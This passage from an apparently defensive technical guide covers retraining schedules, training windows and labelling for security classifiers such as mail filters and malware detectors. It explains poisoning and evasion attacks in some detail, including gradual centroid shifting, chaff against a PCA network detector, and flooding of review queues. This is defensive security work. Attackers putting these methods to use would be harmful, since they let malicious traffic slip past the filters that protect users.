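A fixed schedule triggers retraining even when little has changed. The usual alternative is to retrain only when a drift detector raises an alarm. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* compared the two approaches in 400 experiments on 23,190 Android malware samples from five families. Each experiment sorted one family's samples by date, split them into batches of 50, and trained a model to distinguish that family from another.

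The alarm that worked best needs no labels. It learns what a typical sample in one batch looks like, counts the outliers in the next batch, and signals drift if the ratio of outliers to typical samples changes by more than a set amount. With a neural network as the classifier, the average accuracies were:

| Schedule | Accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 82.5% | all |
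| Retrained on every batch | 96.7% | none |
| Retrained on an alarm | 94.9% | about 65% |

The alarm-triggered version made about 55% more errors, with an error rate of 5.1% compared with 3.3%, although the study calls the last two accuracies comparable. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much effort each retraining takes. Here it took very little, because each model learned from only 60 samples.

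The experiment differs from an operator's situation in several ways. The models separated one malware family from another, and the data included no harmless apps. The researchers tuned the models on the test data, which they say gives an upper bound on performance. They always took the comparison samples from the oldest 50 in the other family, so a retrained model may have partly learned to tell new samples from old ones. The second TESSERACT rule is meant to prevent this mistake. None of the experiments included an attacker.

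Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 3,933 runs on simulated data, loan records and network-intrusion records. He gave each schedule the same small budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings and measured accuracy after the drift began. On the intrusion data, retraining on a fixed calendar averaged 84% accuracy. Retraining when recent errors passed a threshold reached 76%, and retraining when ADWIN, a statistical test, detected a change in the error rate reached 71%. A model that was never retrained fell to 29%. The calendar also did best on simulated data when drift was abrupt or gradual. When the data switched back and forth between two states, the error-based alarms did slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

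The alarms did worse because they used their retraining budgets poorly. Random noise triggered 66–77% of the error threshold's retrainings before any drift had happened. ADWIN used only about 30% of its budget when drift was gradual, because the error rate never jumped sharply enough to trigger it.

The two studies disagree partly because the malware study set no limit on how often its alarm could trigger retraining and counted the retrainings afterwards, while Dasari fixed the maximum number in advance. His alarms also relied on knowing the right label immediately after each prediction, which security operators rarely do. He expects that delayed labels would make the alarms perform even worse. The assumption of immediate labels also weakens his finding that, when the model updated itself after every example, no retraining schedule beat never retraining by a meaningful margin. When attackers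 supply some of the examples, updating after each one also leaves the model most exposed to manipulation.

An alarm that monitors inputs doesn't need labels, but it can react to changes that don't matter. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out that retraining brings little benefit if the drift is far from the inputs the model is asked about. Dasari found a similar case in a data set of card payments. By the midpoint, 190 of its 428 features had shifted, but the model's performance didn't consistently suffer. Only 3.5% of the payments were fraudulent, which made the error rate so erratic that ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. Malicious messages make up a much smaller share of the mail filter's traffic.

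On this evidence, retraining on a fixed schedule is the safer default. The interval between retrainings should also be longer than the total time needed for labelling, training and release. Dasari's simulation could not start a new retraining while another was under way. When the process took 520 steps and the interval was 500, the simulation skipped every second retraining and carried out only about 10 of the 20 budgeted.

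### What each schedule offers an attacker

An attacker can learn a fixed retraining schedule by sending the same test messages every day and noting when the filter's verdicts change. Suppose a mail filter's operator closes each batch of training data on Sunday night and releases the new version three days later. A campaign that starts on Monday morning has just missed a batch, so it runs for ten days before the operator releases a version trained on its messages. A campaign that starts on a random day would run for about six and a half days on average. An attacker who wants to poison the filter would instead send his messages late on Sunday, so that users and analysts have little time to notice anything odd before the batch closes.

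Varying the retraining dates makes poisoning harder, because the attacker has to send his messages early or risk missing the batch. It does less against a campaign against the deployed classifier, because the attacker can wait until he sees a new version go live and start then, which still gives him a full week on average before the next version.

Alarms give the attacker some control over the schedule itself. He can set one off by sending a burst of unusual messages, so that the operator retrains just when those messages make up much of the new batch. Repeated bursts would use up a limited budget, as noise did in Dasari's runs. He can also keep an alarm quiet by changing his messages a little at a time, the kind of drift that ADWIN mostly missed even though nobody was trying to hide it. (Attacks on drift detectors can also decide which examples reach an analyst, which is a labelling problem.)

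A small campaign might go undetected without trying to hide. If 200 of the mail filter's 1,000 daily malicious messages change form, they make up 0.02% of all its mail, so an alarm that monitors all mail would almost certainly miss them. An alarm that monitors only flagged mail would also miss them, because the filter isn't flagging them.

A defender can combine the schedules by retraining on a fixed calendar and letting alarms trigger a limited number of extra retrainings. Alarms never cancel a scheduled retraining, so an attacker who keeps the alarm from firing is no better off than under the calendar alone. Dasari suggests a mixture of this kind for future work but did not test one.

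### The cost of waiting a week

Choosing an interval means comparing the attacks that an ageing filter misses with the burden of each new release. For the mail filter, suppose that a missed malicious message takes up an hour of somebody's time and a wrongly flagged legitimate message takes up six minutes. These figures are invented, as are the other estimates of lost time below, and an operator should substitute its own.

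The jailbreak detector's false negative rate rose by 5.3 percentage points in nine months, or about 0.14 points a week. If the mail filter decayed at that rate, it would miss about 10 more of its 7,000 weekly malicious messages for each week of age. If releases are T weeks apart, the filter's average age is T/2 weeks, so decay accounts for about 5T hours a week.

Each release has three costs:

- Labelling 7,000 messages at 30 seconds each takes 58 hours.
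- Testing the new version takes 17 hours.
- One release in 200 goes wrong and raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% for a day before the operator withdraws it. That wrongly flags about 9,000 extra messages and costs 900 hours, or 4.5 hours per release on average.

The total is about 80 hours per release, or 80/T hours a week. In general, if a is the number of extra misses for each week of age and R is the cost of a release, the weekly cost is

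aT/2 + R/T

which is lowest when T = √(2R/a). With a = 10 and R = 80, the best interval is four weeks.

As well as slow decay, the filter faces some attacks that change suddenly. Suppose that once every ten weeks on average, 200 of the daily malicious messages switch as in the example above, and the filter misses them all until a new version catches them. The filter was already missing 2% of them, so the switch adds 196 misses a day, or 1,372 for each week of delay. Averaged over ten weeks, this raises a from 10 to about 147.

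| Interval | Weekly cost with slow decay only | Weekly cost with a sudden change every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Half a week | 163 hours | 197 hours |
| 1 week | 85 hours | 154 hours |
| 2 weeks | 50 hours | 187 hours |
| 4 weeks | 40 hours | 314 hours |
| 8 weeks | 50 hours | 599 hours |

The best retraining interval falls from four weeks to about one, or to about five days if attackers know the retraining schedule and start each campaign just after a batch closes. An operator who measures only average decay, as most published tests do, would therefore retrain too rarely if sudden changes are common.

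Labelling makes up most of the work of a release here, but only because the operator labels a new set of 7,000 messages each time. If analysts label 1,000 messages a day whatever the schedule, releasing more often requires no extra labels. The work per release then drops to about 22 hours, and the best interval between releases drops to about four days.

The table leaves out the three days between closing a batch and releasing the new version, because this delay adds the same number of misses on every schedule. It lets through 588 extra messages per campaign, or about 59 hours' worth of misses a week. Moving from weekly to twice-weekly retraining would prevent only about 37 hours' worth of misses and add 80 hours of release work. This operator should speed up labelling and testing before it retrains more often, and the worst campaigns may need a separate way to update the filter within a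 day.

The risk of a bad release is the hardest number to estimate, but if one release in 20 went wrong instead of one in 200, the best interval would grow only from seven days to nine. How bad the release is can matter more. If one release in 200 were as bad as the poisoned SpamBayes filter, which misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, a single day of errors would waste about 36,000 hours, and the best interval would be nearly two weeks.

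Retraining less often is still a weak defence against poisoning. Poisoned messages stay in the training pool and can affect every later version until someone removes them or they become too old to use, whereas in the formula each release is a separate risk. Waiting another week helps only if the operator uses the time to look for poisoned messages.

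## Deciding how much of the past to keep

The training window determines how long each example stays in use. If the mail filter's operator keeps ten weeks of data, the pool stays at 70,000 items and each weekly batch of 7,000 replaces a tenth of it. If the operator keeps one week, each batch replaces everything. The shorter window lets the filter adapt sooner to new attacks and new kinds of legitimate mail, but it also lets an attacker take over a larger share of the training data in the same time.

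*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out this trade-off for a very simple detector. Its formulas don't apply directly to a spam filter or a neural network, but they separate the effect of the window from that of the attacker's share.

### A detector that learns an average

The detector turns each input into a list of numbers, which it treats as a point in space. The centre is the average of the training points, and the operator sets a fixed radius around it by hand. The detector flags any input outside that radius. It learns only from the inputs it accepts, and each one moves the centre slightly towards itself.

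Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input three radii from the centre. He can't train the detector on that input, because the detector would reject it. Instead he sends acceptable inputs that lie just inside the boundary, on the straight line from the centre to the malicious input. Each one moves the centre slightly along the line, so the next can lie slightly further out. Once the centre has moved two radii, the malicious input is inside the boundary. Points on the boundary are his best choice at every step, because points further from the centre move it more.

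Let D be the distance that the centre has moved, measured in radii. If the detector started with n points and keeps everything, the first attack point moves the average by 1/(n + 1), the second by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

To cause a shift of D radii, the attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. With n = 70,000, a shift of two radii takes at least 447,000 points or so. A shift of three takes at least 1.3 million or so, because each point has less effect as the memory grows.

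With a fixed window, the detector discards one point for each that it adds. The memory stays at n points, so every attack point moves the centre by the same 1/n:

D = i/n

Moving the center by two radii now takes 140,000 examples. If the attacker supplied all 7,000 new examples each week, this would take 20 weeks, compared with 64 weeks if the detector kept all past data.

The formula is exact if the detector removes the current average each time, which makes old data fade gradually. It also holds on average if the detector discards a random point. An ordinary window discards the oldest point, which by the same reasoning makes the attack easier. The first 70,000 points it discards are all honest ones that were limiting how far the centre moved, so the attacker needs only about 81,000 points to move it two radii.

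Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point nearest to the new one, which should preserve variety in the training data. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. When the data had many dimensions, this rule was less secure than removing the average.

### When honest data keeps arriving

An attacker rarely supplies all the new data. Suppose that he supplies a share v of it, and that the rest is honest and still averages out at the original centre. When the centre has moved by D, each attack point pulls it forward by 1/n and each honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. The expected movement per new point is

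[v − (1 − v)D] / n

The two pulls balance when the centre has shifted by D = v/(1 − v) radii, where v is the attacker's share of the new data, so the expected shift never exceeds that value. The limit is 0.053 radii when the attacker supplies 5% of the new data, 0.25 at 20% and 1.0 at 50%. To move the centre by two radii, the attacker would need to supply two-thirds of the new data, however long the attack lasted.

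The window length n doesn't appear in the ceiling. It appears in the formula for the expected shift after i new points, honest and malicious together:

E(D) = [v/(1 − v)] · [1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i]

In this fixed-window model, then, the window length determines how fast the attack can move the centre, and the attacker's share determines how far. Keeping all past data doesn't change that limit, because a growing memory weakens both pulls equally, but the centre approaches it more and more slowly.

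A longer memory slows learning from legitimate traffic by almost the same factor as it slows an attacker. The table compares how fast the average follows a real change in legitimate traffic, small enough for the detector to accept, with how fast a 5% attacker moves it. The figures are for 7,000 new points a week, with old data fading gradually in the two fixed windows.

| What the operator keeps | Attacker reaches 90% of his limit | Average follows 90% of a genuine change |
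|---|---|---|
| 7,000 points | 2.4 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 70,000 points | 24 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Everything, starting from 70,000 | 103 weeks | 90 weeks |

No window in this table gives both fast learning and slow poisoning. A longer window gives more time to notice an attack, but the damage also lasts longer if nobody removes the attack points. With a window of 70,000 points, 90% of the shift fades within 23 weeks of the attacker stopping, while with full memory the pool has to grow tenfold before the shift fades that much.

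A longer window helps more against a short burst of malicious data than against a steady supply. If an attacker gets 2,000 messages into the mail filter's pool in one week, they make up 29% of that week's batch but only 2.9% of a ten-week pool. An attacker who supplies 5% of every batch eventually supplies 5% of the pool with either window. Dilution doesn't stop attacks that need only a fixed number of examples, however large the pool.

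Very short windows also make the detector erratic, because the ceiling applies only to the average shift. For an attacker who supplies 5% of the data and a window of 100 points, Kloft and Laskov's variance formula gives an upper limit of about 0.07 radii on typical fluctuations, which is more than the ceiling. With 70,000 points, the limit is about 0.003 radii.

### Stopping when false alarms rise

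These results assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and always knows where the centre is. Kloft and Laskov defend this assumption by arguing that somebody who can watch the same traffic can estimate the centre fairly well. An attacker who knows less would do worse, so the assumption is conservative.

The ceiling also depends on an assumption that favours the operator, namely that the detector accepts every legitimate input, however far the centre has moved. In practice, a shifted boundary leaves some legitimate inputs outside. The detector flags these inputs and stops learning from them, so they no longer help hold the centre back.

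Kloft and Laskov dropped this assumption and added a safeguard. If the false positive rate passes a limit α, the detector stops learning and goes back to a safe earlier centre. The expected shift then never exceeds

[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

With a limit of 0.5%, the ceilings rise only slightly, to 0.058, 0.26 and 1.01 radii for the same three shares. The proof also requires legitimate inputs to lie symmetrically around the original centre along the line of attack.

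To apply the safeguard, the operator has to know the false positive rate before the detector learns from new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding that data back until there is enough for a reliable estimate, for example for 24 hours. The right limit on the rate depends on the system. At a rate of 0.5%, the mail filter would wrongly flag almost 5,000 messages a day, so its operator would want a much lower limit.

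A genuine change in legitimate traffic is a harder problem, because it also causes false alarms. The safeguard would then restore the old centre just when the operator needs a new one. The proofs don't cover this case because they assume that honest data keeps the same average. Someone still has to look at the flagged traffic and decide whether the change is legitimate.

### Tests on real web traffic

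To test the theory, Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 web requests from ten days of traffic at a German research institute, together with 69 attacks based on 20 real exploits. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences in it. They set the radius so that about 0.1% of normal requests fell outside.

A real attacker would have to build valid requests that also have the features the attack needs. Kloft and Laskov did this by joining pieces of ordinary requests and hiding the result where a web server ignores it, such as in the body of a request type that doesn't need one, though this can make the requests suspiciously long.

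Even so, when the attacker supplied all the new data, he got every exploit past the detector with modest effort. The detector started with 250 training points, and each time it added a new point, it discarded the old point nearest the new one. The attacker needed to supply only 2% to 35% as many points as the detector started with.

For an attacker who supplies only part of the traffic, Kloft and Laskov calculated the smallest share that would work for each exploit. The answers ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. They then simulated the easiest and hardest cases:

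| Exploit | Share predicted by the theory | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the boundary | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| Farthest from the boundary | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The theory was therefore accurate for this detector. Kloft and Laskov argue that supplying so much traffic would take a great deal of resources at a busy site. It may take fewer where the operator trains on a small selection of its traffic. An attacker who sustained the 11% share from the earlier mail-filter example could get 5 of the 20 exploits past this web detector.

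The tests also weaken the case for keeping all past data. All 20 exploits lay less than 0.18 radii outside the boundary, much closer than the two radii in the worked example. To move the centre by 0.18 radii, an attacker who supplied all the new data would need about 12,500 points against a fixed window of 70,000 and about 13,700 against full memory. The logarithm makes a large difference only when the attacker has to move the centre a long way.

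### Slow poisoning over several retrainings

Attackers can also exploit a detector that retrains in batches by making small changes to their traffic before each retraining. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied poisoning of a detector for backbone networks, which carry traffic between major hubs. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in how traffic rises and falls across the network. It treats those patterns as normal and flags traffic that they don't explain.

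In this case the attacker plans to flood one route. Beforehand, he sends extra traffic along it, which the researchers call chaff. PCA finds the directions in which the data varies most, so enough chaff makes variation on that route one of the normal patterns, and the flood looks less unusual. In the team's early tests, the most effective method was to add more chaff when the attacker's link was already busy.

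The detector missed 4% of floods when it trained on clean data. Chaff that increased traffic on the route's links by an average of 4% doubled that rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. In the slower "boiling frog" version of the attack, the attacker increased the volume of chaff by 5% each week. After three weeks, he had a 50% chance of getting a flood past the detector, because each retraining had led it to treat the previous week's chaff as normal.

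Old data is worth storing even when the classifier no longer trains on it, because it can reveal gradual changes. If a measurement rises 5% a week, a check that compares each week's data only with the week before would show only the 5% increases. A comparison with data from 12 weeks earlier would show a rise of about 80%, though the operator would still have to work out whether ordinary growth explained it.

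Changing the learning method can also help. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, found the detector much more resilient after they replaced PCA with an alternative less sensitive to extreme values. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can’t Boil This Frog*, found that autoencoders in industrial control systems were fairly robust to gradual poisoning. Autoencoders are neural networks that learn to reconstruct normal readings and flag any that they reconstruct badly. Physical equipment probably gives an attacker less freedom than a network link or an inbox, so the result may not transfer to spam filters.

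### Forgetting old attacks

With a short window, a classifier can stop catching attacks it used to recognise. If the mail filter keeps ten weeks of data, a campaign that stopped eleven weeks ago has no examples left in the pool. The spammer can then try sending it again unchanged.

A neural network can forget even sooner if the operator keeps training it on new data alone, because the training changes the weights that its older knowledge depended on. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) argues that it matters for malware even though individual files go out of use quickly. Malware developers reuse code, so families and their characteristic features persist, evolve and reappear.

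The usual remedy is replay, in which the operator keeps a small store of old labelled examples and mixes some into each round of training. SEED, a malware detector, combines replay with a limit on how training can change the network. It records the directions in which training on earlier malware changed the weights, then allows new changes only at right angles to them. This makes learning a new family less likely to damage the detector's ability to recognise an old one.

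Amalapuram and colleagues compared SEED with HCL, a detector that retrains on all its labelled data whenever new labels arrive. They trained on the first five months of a Windows data set and tested on the next seven months. For an Android data set, they trained on the first year and tested on the next two years. An analyst labelled a limited number of files in each test month. The scores below are the area under time of a monthly measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds.

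| Data set | HCL, all early data labelled | HCL, part of it labelled | SEED, part of it labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | 0.795 | 0.613 | 0.810 |
| Android apps | 0.879 | 0.780 | 0.855 |

SEED came close to fully labelled HCL on Android and slightly beat it on Windows, with access to only a small part of the old data. But the two detectors also learn differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the result came from replay. An earlier study that Amalapuram and colleagues describe provides better evidence of replay's effect. It tested several methods on three malware data sets and found that replaying some of the old data improved classification.

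Replay can require little data. If the mail filter received one new campaign a week and the operator kept 50 examples of each, the store would hold 2,600 messages after a year. The operator should also keep legitimate mail from the same dates, for the same reason as the second TESSERACT rule. Old labels need occasional review too, because real drift can make them wrong.

Replay can also limit poisoning if the stored examples are clean. Suppose that half of each training set comes from old examples that outsiders can't tamper with. An attacker who controls 20% of the new data then controls 10% of the total, and in Kloft and Laskov's model the farthest he can move the average falls from 0.25 radii to 0.11. The drawback is that the average also moves only half as far as any genuine change in the data, however long the operator waits.

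But a poisoned example in the store can do harm for longer than one in an ordinary window, because it may never become too old to use. SEED waits a fixed period before adding new examples to its store, so that unreliable labels have time to settle. The same delay would give an operator time to find planted examples. Amalapuram and colleagues tested the delay with 10–80% of labels wrong, but not against an attacker who chose the examples to cause harm.

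### Training from scratch or continuing from the old version

An operator can retrain in two ways. Cold-start retraining discards the old model and trains a new one on all the available data. Warm-start fine-tuning continues training the existing model on the new labels. Fine-tuning takes less computing time, and it suits an operator that can't keep much old data, for instance because customers expect their mail to be deleted.

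But fine-tuning on the new batch alone gives an attacker more influence. The 70 planted messages in the earlier example would make up 1% of the training data instead of about 0.09%. The share of recent data is the same as with a one-week window, although the fine-tuned model also keeps what it learned before. Mixing in 21,000 replayed messages would reduce the attacker's share of that round to 0.25%.

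The choice also affects how easily the operator can recover. If an analyst finds the 70 messages a month later, an operator that trains from scratch can delete them and train a clean version. It also has to check any examples that the poisoned versions labelled or selected in the meantime. If the operator fine-tunes instead, deleting the messages from the pool does not remove their effect, because they have already changed the model's weights. The operator has to go back to a version from before the attack and repeat the later updates without them, which requires old versions of the model and dated copies of every batch.

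For some classifiers, the two methods give the same result. SpamBayes is one of these, because it stores only counts of the messages that contain each word. An operator with copies of the planted messages can subtract them from the counts.

Li and colleagues report that neither training from scratch nor fine-tuning gives good accuracy when new labels are scarce. A model trained from scratch learns mostly from the plentiful old examples, while fine-tuning has too few new ones. Their detector, AdvDA, trains on old and new labelled files together and penalises the network for representing the two groups differently, so that what it learns from old files applies to new ones.

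Li and colleagues then tested whether to include old files when training against disguised malware. The MalGuise attack rewrites a malicious program, without changing what it does, until the detector accepts it. MalGuise succeeded against the original AdvDA 13% of the time. Training on rewritten versions of recent malware reduced that to 5.1%. Adding rewritten versions of the old malware reduced it only to 3.2%, but detection of ordinary malware fell by 32–44% and training took about 77 times as long.

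They got the opposite result for an attack that directly changes the measurements the detector receives. When they altered only the recent files in training, the attack still succeeded 28.6% of the time, but altering the old files as well reduced this to as little as 3.2%. The old files were worth the extra work against this attack but harmful against the other, so an operator can't decide which data to keep by age alone.

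When training takes little compute, as it does for most spam filters, training from scratch on a long window is safer because the operator can undo its mistakes. The operator of a large neural network could fine-tune it each week with replay and rebuild it from stored data every quarter. A planted message deleted from the store could then influence the model for at most about 13 more weeks.

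## Collecting and labelling the new examples

An operator can choose which data sources to use, how much to accept from each, and which items an analyst should review, even though it can't vet every stranger who supplies training data.

### Who can write to each source

The table lists the usual sources, starting with the easiest for an outsider to write to. The times are rough estimates, not measurements.

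| Source | Who can add to it | When a new attack appears in it |
|---|---|---|
| Live traffic | Anyone who can send a message | At once, but without a label |
| User reports | Anyone with an account | Within minutes or hours, if users notice the attack |
| Shared malware feeds | Anyone who uploads a file to a scanning service | Within hours or days, though the labels take longer to settle |
| Decoy systems | Anyone who finds a decoy | Within hours or days, once the attack reaches a decoy |
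| Paid bug reports | Outsiders whose findings the operator can reproduce | Days or weeks after the discovery, sometimes before criminals use it |
| The operator's own test attacks | The operator's staff | Before any real attack, if the staff think of it |

A decoy is an address, account or machine with no real user, so anything that reaches it is suspect. Paid bug reports come from people rewarded for showing the operator a way past the classifier.

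Among the first four sources, the faster ones tend to be easier for outsiders to add data to, because they are fast only if nobody checks the material before it arrives. The last two sources are exceptions because they can reveal an attack before criminals use it, and outsiders have little or no influence over the labels. But they cover only what researchers and staff thought of, so an operator that trained on nothing else would miss whatever attackers invented themselves.

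Attackers can influence a data source even when it looks closed to them. For example, someone who finds a decoy email address can subscribe it to a rival's newsletter. If the operator labels all mail to decoys as spam, it will then train its filter to block the rival.

One precaution is to limit each source's share of the batch. If user reports can fill at most 700 of the 7,000 places in the mail filter's weekly batch, an attacker who controlled every report would control at most 10% of the batch.

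### What user reports leave out

*The War Against Spam*, an older account of Gmail's defences by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains why honest reports are also hard to use. Google's filter relied heavily on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons, but many people rarely or never pressed them. Users also report only the filter's mistakes, so the operator has to guess which unreported messages the filter classified correctly.

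This guess is dangerous during a new campaign. Suppose that 1,400 messages from one campaign get past the mail filter in a week and that a tenth of the recipients report them. If the operator counts every unreported message as legitimate, the training pool gains 140 of these messages labelled malicious and 1,260 labelled legitimate. The filter would then learn to let the campaign through, even if no attacker had tried to poison the training data.

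It is safer to treat unreported messages as unlabelled. The operator can also apply one report to all nearly identical messages. A correct report would then label the whole campaign correctly, but a false one would mislabel every message in the group. The operator should therefore wait until several unconnected accounts have reported the same group, or have an analyst look at one of the messages.

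### Limits, weights and reputation

The simplest control on reports is to limit how many items the operator accepts from one account. Suppose an attacker wants to supply 5% of the mail filter's weekly batch, or 350 items. He needs one account if there is no limit, 18 if the limit is 20 items per account, and 350 if the limit is one.

The protection this gives depends on the price of an account. Taylor and colleagues report that spammers used programs to create thousands of accounts on free mail services. The services required new users to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle meant to stop such programs, so the spammers passed the puzzles to people. Some were paid, while others didn't know whom they were helping. Attackers can also buy accounts, as Bursztein's description of the Gmail attacks showed.

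With a weekly limit of 20 items per account, an attacker with 2,000 accounts could offer 40,000 items a week, far more than the whole batch. Even with a limit of one, he could supply 29% of the batch. He can also reuse the accounts the next week unless the operator closes them.

If an account costs c and the limit is L items, the accounts needed for a 5% share cost the attacker about 350c/L. Lowering L is an easy way to raise that total, but it discards the work of honest people who report a lot. Raising c is often better. The operator could accept reports only from paying customers, or from accounts that are several months old and have a history of ordinary mail. It should also find out what such accounts sell for, since a limit that only makes the attacker buy 18 cheap accounts gives little protection.

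Instead of setting a fixed limit, the operator can give each report less weight as an account sends more of them. For example, n reports from one account could count as √n, so 100 reports would count as 10. To match 350 people who report one message each, an attacker would have to report 122,500 messages from a single account, about 380 from each of 18 accounts, or one from each of 350 accounts. Under any rule that discounts volume, an attacker gains influence by spreading the same number of reports over more accounts, so this method also depends on accounts being expensive.

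Reporter reputation gives more weight to people whose earlier reports were right. A simple score is

(c + 1) / (c + w + 2)

where c here is the number of correct reports from an account and w is the number of wrong ones. A new account scores 0.5, and one with eight correct reports and no wrong ones scores 0.9.

The attacker can easily earn that score by sending obvious spam to his own accounts and reporting it. For 18 accounts, this takes 144 reports. If each account then makes 20 false reports, those 360 reports carry as much weight as 324 fully trusted ones, compared with 180 if the accounts were new. The scores fall to 0.3 once the operator finds the false reports, but the operator may already have trained the classifier on them.

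This trick is harder if the score counts only reports that corrected the filter and that an analyst later confirmed. To build a reputation, the attacker would then have to give the defender spam that gets past the filter.

Taylor and colleagues describe a Google system that also kept reputations for senders. It counted the spam and legitimate mail from each internet address and domain, and immediately labelled messages from the worst sources as spam. Spammers responded by sending from free mail services with good reputations. Attackers can exploit reporter reputation in the same way, by taking over or buying an account that an honest person built up.

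### Choosing what analysts label

Li and colleagues describe two ways to label new malware. An expert can take the program apart, or somebody can run it in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and study what it does. Neither method is practical for every new file. Amalapuram and colleagues estimate that an analyst can review about 80 files a day, so a batch of 7,000 would take one person about 88 working days.

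Active learning uses the current classifier to choose which items to label. The standard method, uncertainty sampling, picks the items with the least certain predictions. *ActDroid* (2024) found that active learning could make up for accuracy lost to labelling delays in Android malware detection, while using up to 76% fewer labels.

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) introduced HCL, the detector from the comparison with SEED, in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*. Much of the later work builds on HCL or uses it as a point of comparison. One part of the classifier turns each app into a list of numbers that serves as its position in space. Training puts apps from the same malware family very close together, keeps different malware families fairly close to each other, and pushes malware and harmless apps far apart. Apps from a malware family that the classifier has never seen should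 therefore land nearer to other malware than to harmless apps.

To measure uncertainty, the method gives a new app a provisional label, finds the most similar training apps, and calculates how badly the new app fits among them:

mean of max(0, d − m) over neighbours with the same label + mean of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours with the other label + λ·u

Here d is the distance to a neighbour, m is a fixed margin, u is the uncertainty of the classifier's prediction, and λ is the weight given to u. If the classifier classifies an app as harmless but the app lies close to known malware, the second term is large and the app goes to an analyst.

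Chen and colleagues tested this on apps from 2012–2018 and 2019–2021, about 10% of them malware. Each month they labelled a fixed number of new apps, retrained the classifier, and tested it on the next month's apps. The table gives the average false negative rates for their method and for a linear classifier with uncertainty sampling, which was the best older method in most of the tests. False positive rates stayed below 1% throughout.

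| Labels per month | 2012–2018 apps, older method | 2012–2018 apps, new method | 2019–2021 apps, older method | 2019–2021 apps, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

On the older apps, a classifier that never retrained missed 38% of malware on average. Labelling even 50 of the new apps each month, a little over 1% of them, cut that rate by more than half.

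Chen and colleagues also say that their method reduced labelling work eightfold, because it reached an F1 score of 89% with 50 labels a month while older methods needed 400. But the linear classifier already scored 87.7% with 50, so the size of the saving depends heavily on the chosen target. The improvement on the newer apps is more convincing, although raising the budget from 50 to 200 labels made no difference there.

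Real analysts would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The study used VirusTotal verdicts that had settled over time in place of an analyst's answers. In the newer data set, it also used only malware that more than 15 antivirus engines flagged and harmless apps that none flagged. This left out the disputed apps, which an analyst would find hardest.

### Which selection methods work

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compares eight ways of choosing what to label, using 1.5 million Windows files from 2017 and 2018, and Android apps from 2017 to 2022. The table shows the share of malware caught at a false positive rate of 1% for a set of decision trees on the Windows files and a linear classifier on the Android apps.

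| Selection method | Windows, 1% labelled | Windows, 10% labelled | Android, 1% labelled | Android, 10% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.0% | 79.0% | 72.9% | 76.6% |
| Most uncertain | 59.4% | 85.5% | 76.0% | 82.3% |
| BADGE | 69.0% | 84.8% | 78.6% | 83.5% |
| CoreSet | 55.7% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 79.0% |

Without retraining, the classifiers caught 56.6% of the Windows malware and 74.9% of the Android malware. With every new file labelled, they caught 86.7% and 82.2%. Labelling a well-chosen 10% worked nearly as well as labelling everything for the Windows malware, and slightly better for the Android malware.

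BADGE selects files that would change the classifier a lot and that differ from one another. CoreSet repeatedly picks the file furthest from everything already chosen. With a 1% budget, CoreSet did slightly worse than no retraining on both data sets. Minnei and colleagues explain that a small selection can consist mostly of harmless files or outliers, and training on it can make the classifier worse.

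Other studies also suggest that labelling the strangest files is a poor use of effort. Amalapuram and colleagues found that the files furthest from their stored examples were mostly harmless, and that labelling them biased the classifier towards harmless verdicts. They got better results by choosing files close to the stored examples, half near known malware and half near known harmless files. Chen and colleagues used CADE's drift scores to choose 50 apps a month from the 2012–2018 set, and the same kind of linear classifier missed 36% of malware, compared with 17% under uncertainty sampling.

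Minnei and colleagues retrained a classifier on analysts' labels, then had it label a limited number of the files it was most confident about. Adding these labels to the training data helped only when analysts had labelled less than about 2% of the files. Retraining on the classifier's own labels alone gave worse results than not retraining.

### Flooding and steering the review queue

None of these comparisons included an attacker trying to influence the selection. Suppose the mail filter's operator sends analysts the 7,000 most uncertain messages each week. An attacker who can write messages that confuse the filter could fill that queue by sending 1,000 a day. The analysts would then label no messages from a real campaign that started the same week.

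Random selection would prevent this, because seven thousand decoys among seven million messages would take up only about seven places in the queue. But a new campaign of 1,400 messages would take up only one or two. Random selection works better in the malware studies because at least a tenth of their files are malicious, compared with 0.1% of the mail filter's traffic.

The operator therefore needs a way to choose suspicious messages, but it can use several. It might reserve 2,000 places in the labelling queue for uncertain messages, 2,000 for user reports, 2,000 for unusual messages and 1,000 for random ones. An attacker who floods one category then gets at most 2,000 places. The operator can also label no more than 20 messages from any group of near-copies, so that an attacker would need 350 different kinds of message to fill the whole queue.

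A more careful attacker writes malicious messages that the filter scores as clearly benign and poisoned messages that score near its threshold. Uncertainty sampling is particularly useful for poisoning because it selects examples near the threshold, which often have the most influence on the next version's threshold.

Both tricks are easier if the attacker can see the filter's scores. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting users' spam folders by score, which would help people find legitimate mail that the filter had blocked. They saw that it would also help spammers, who regularly test whether their messages get through.

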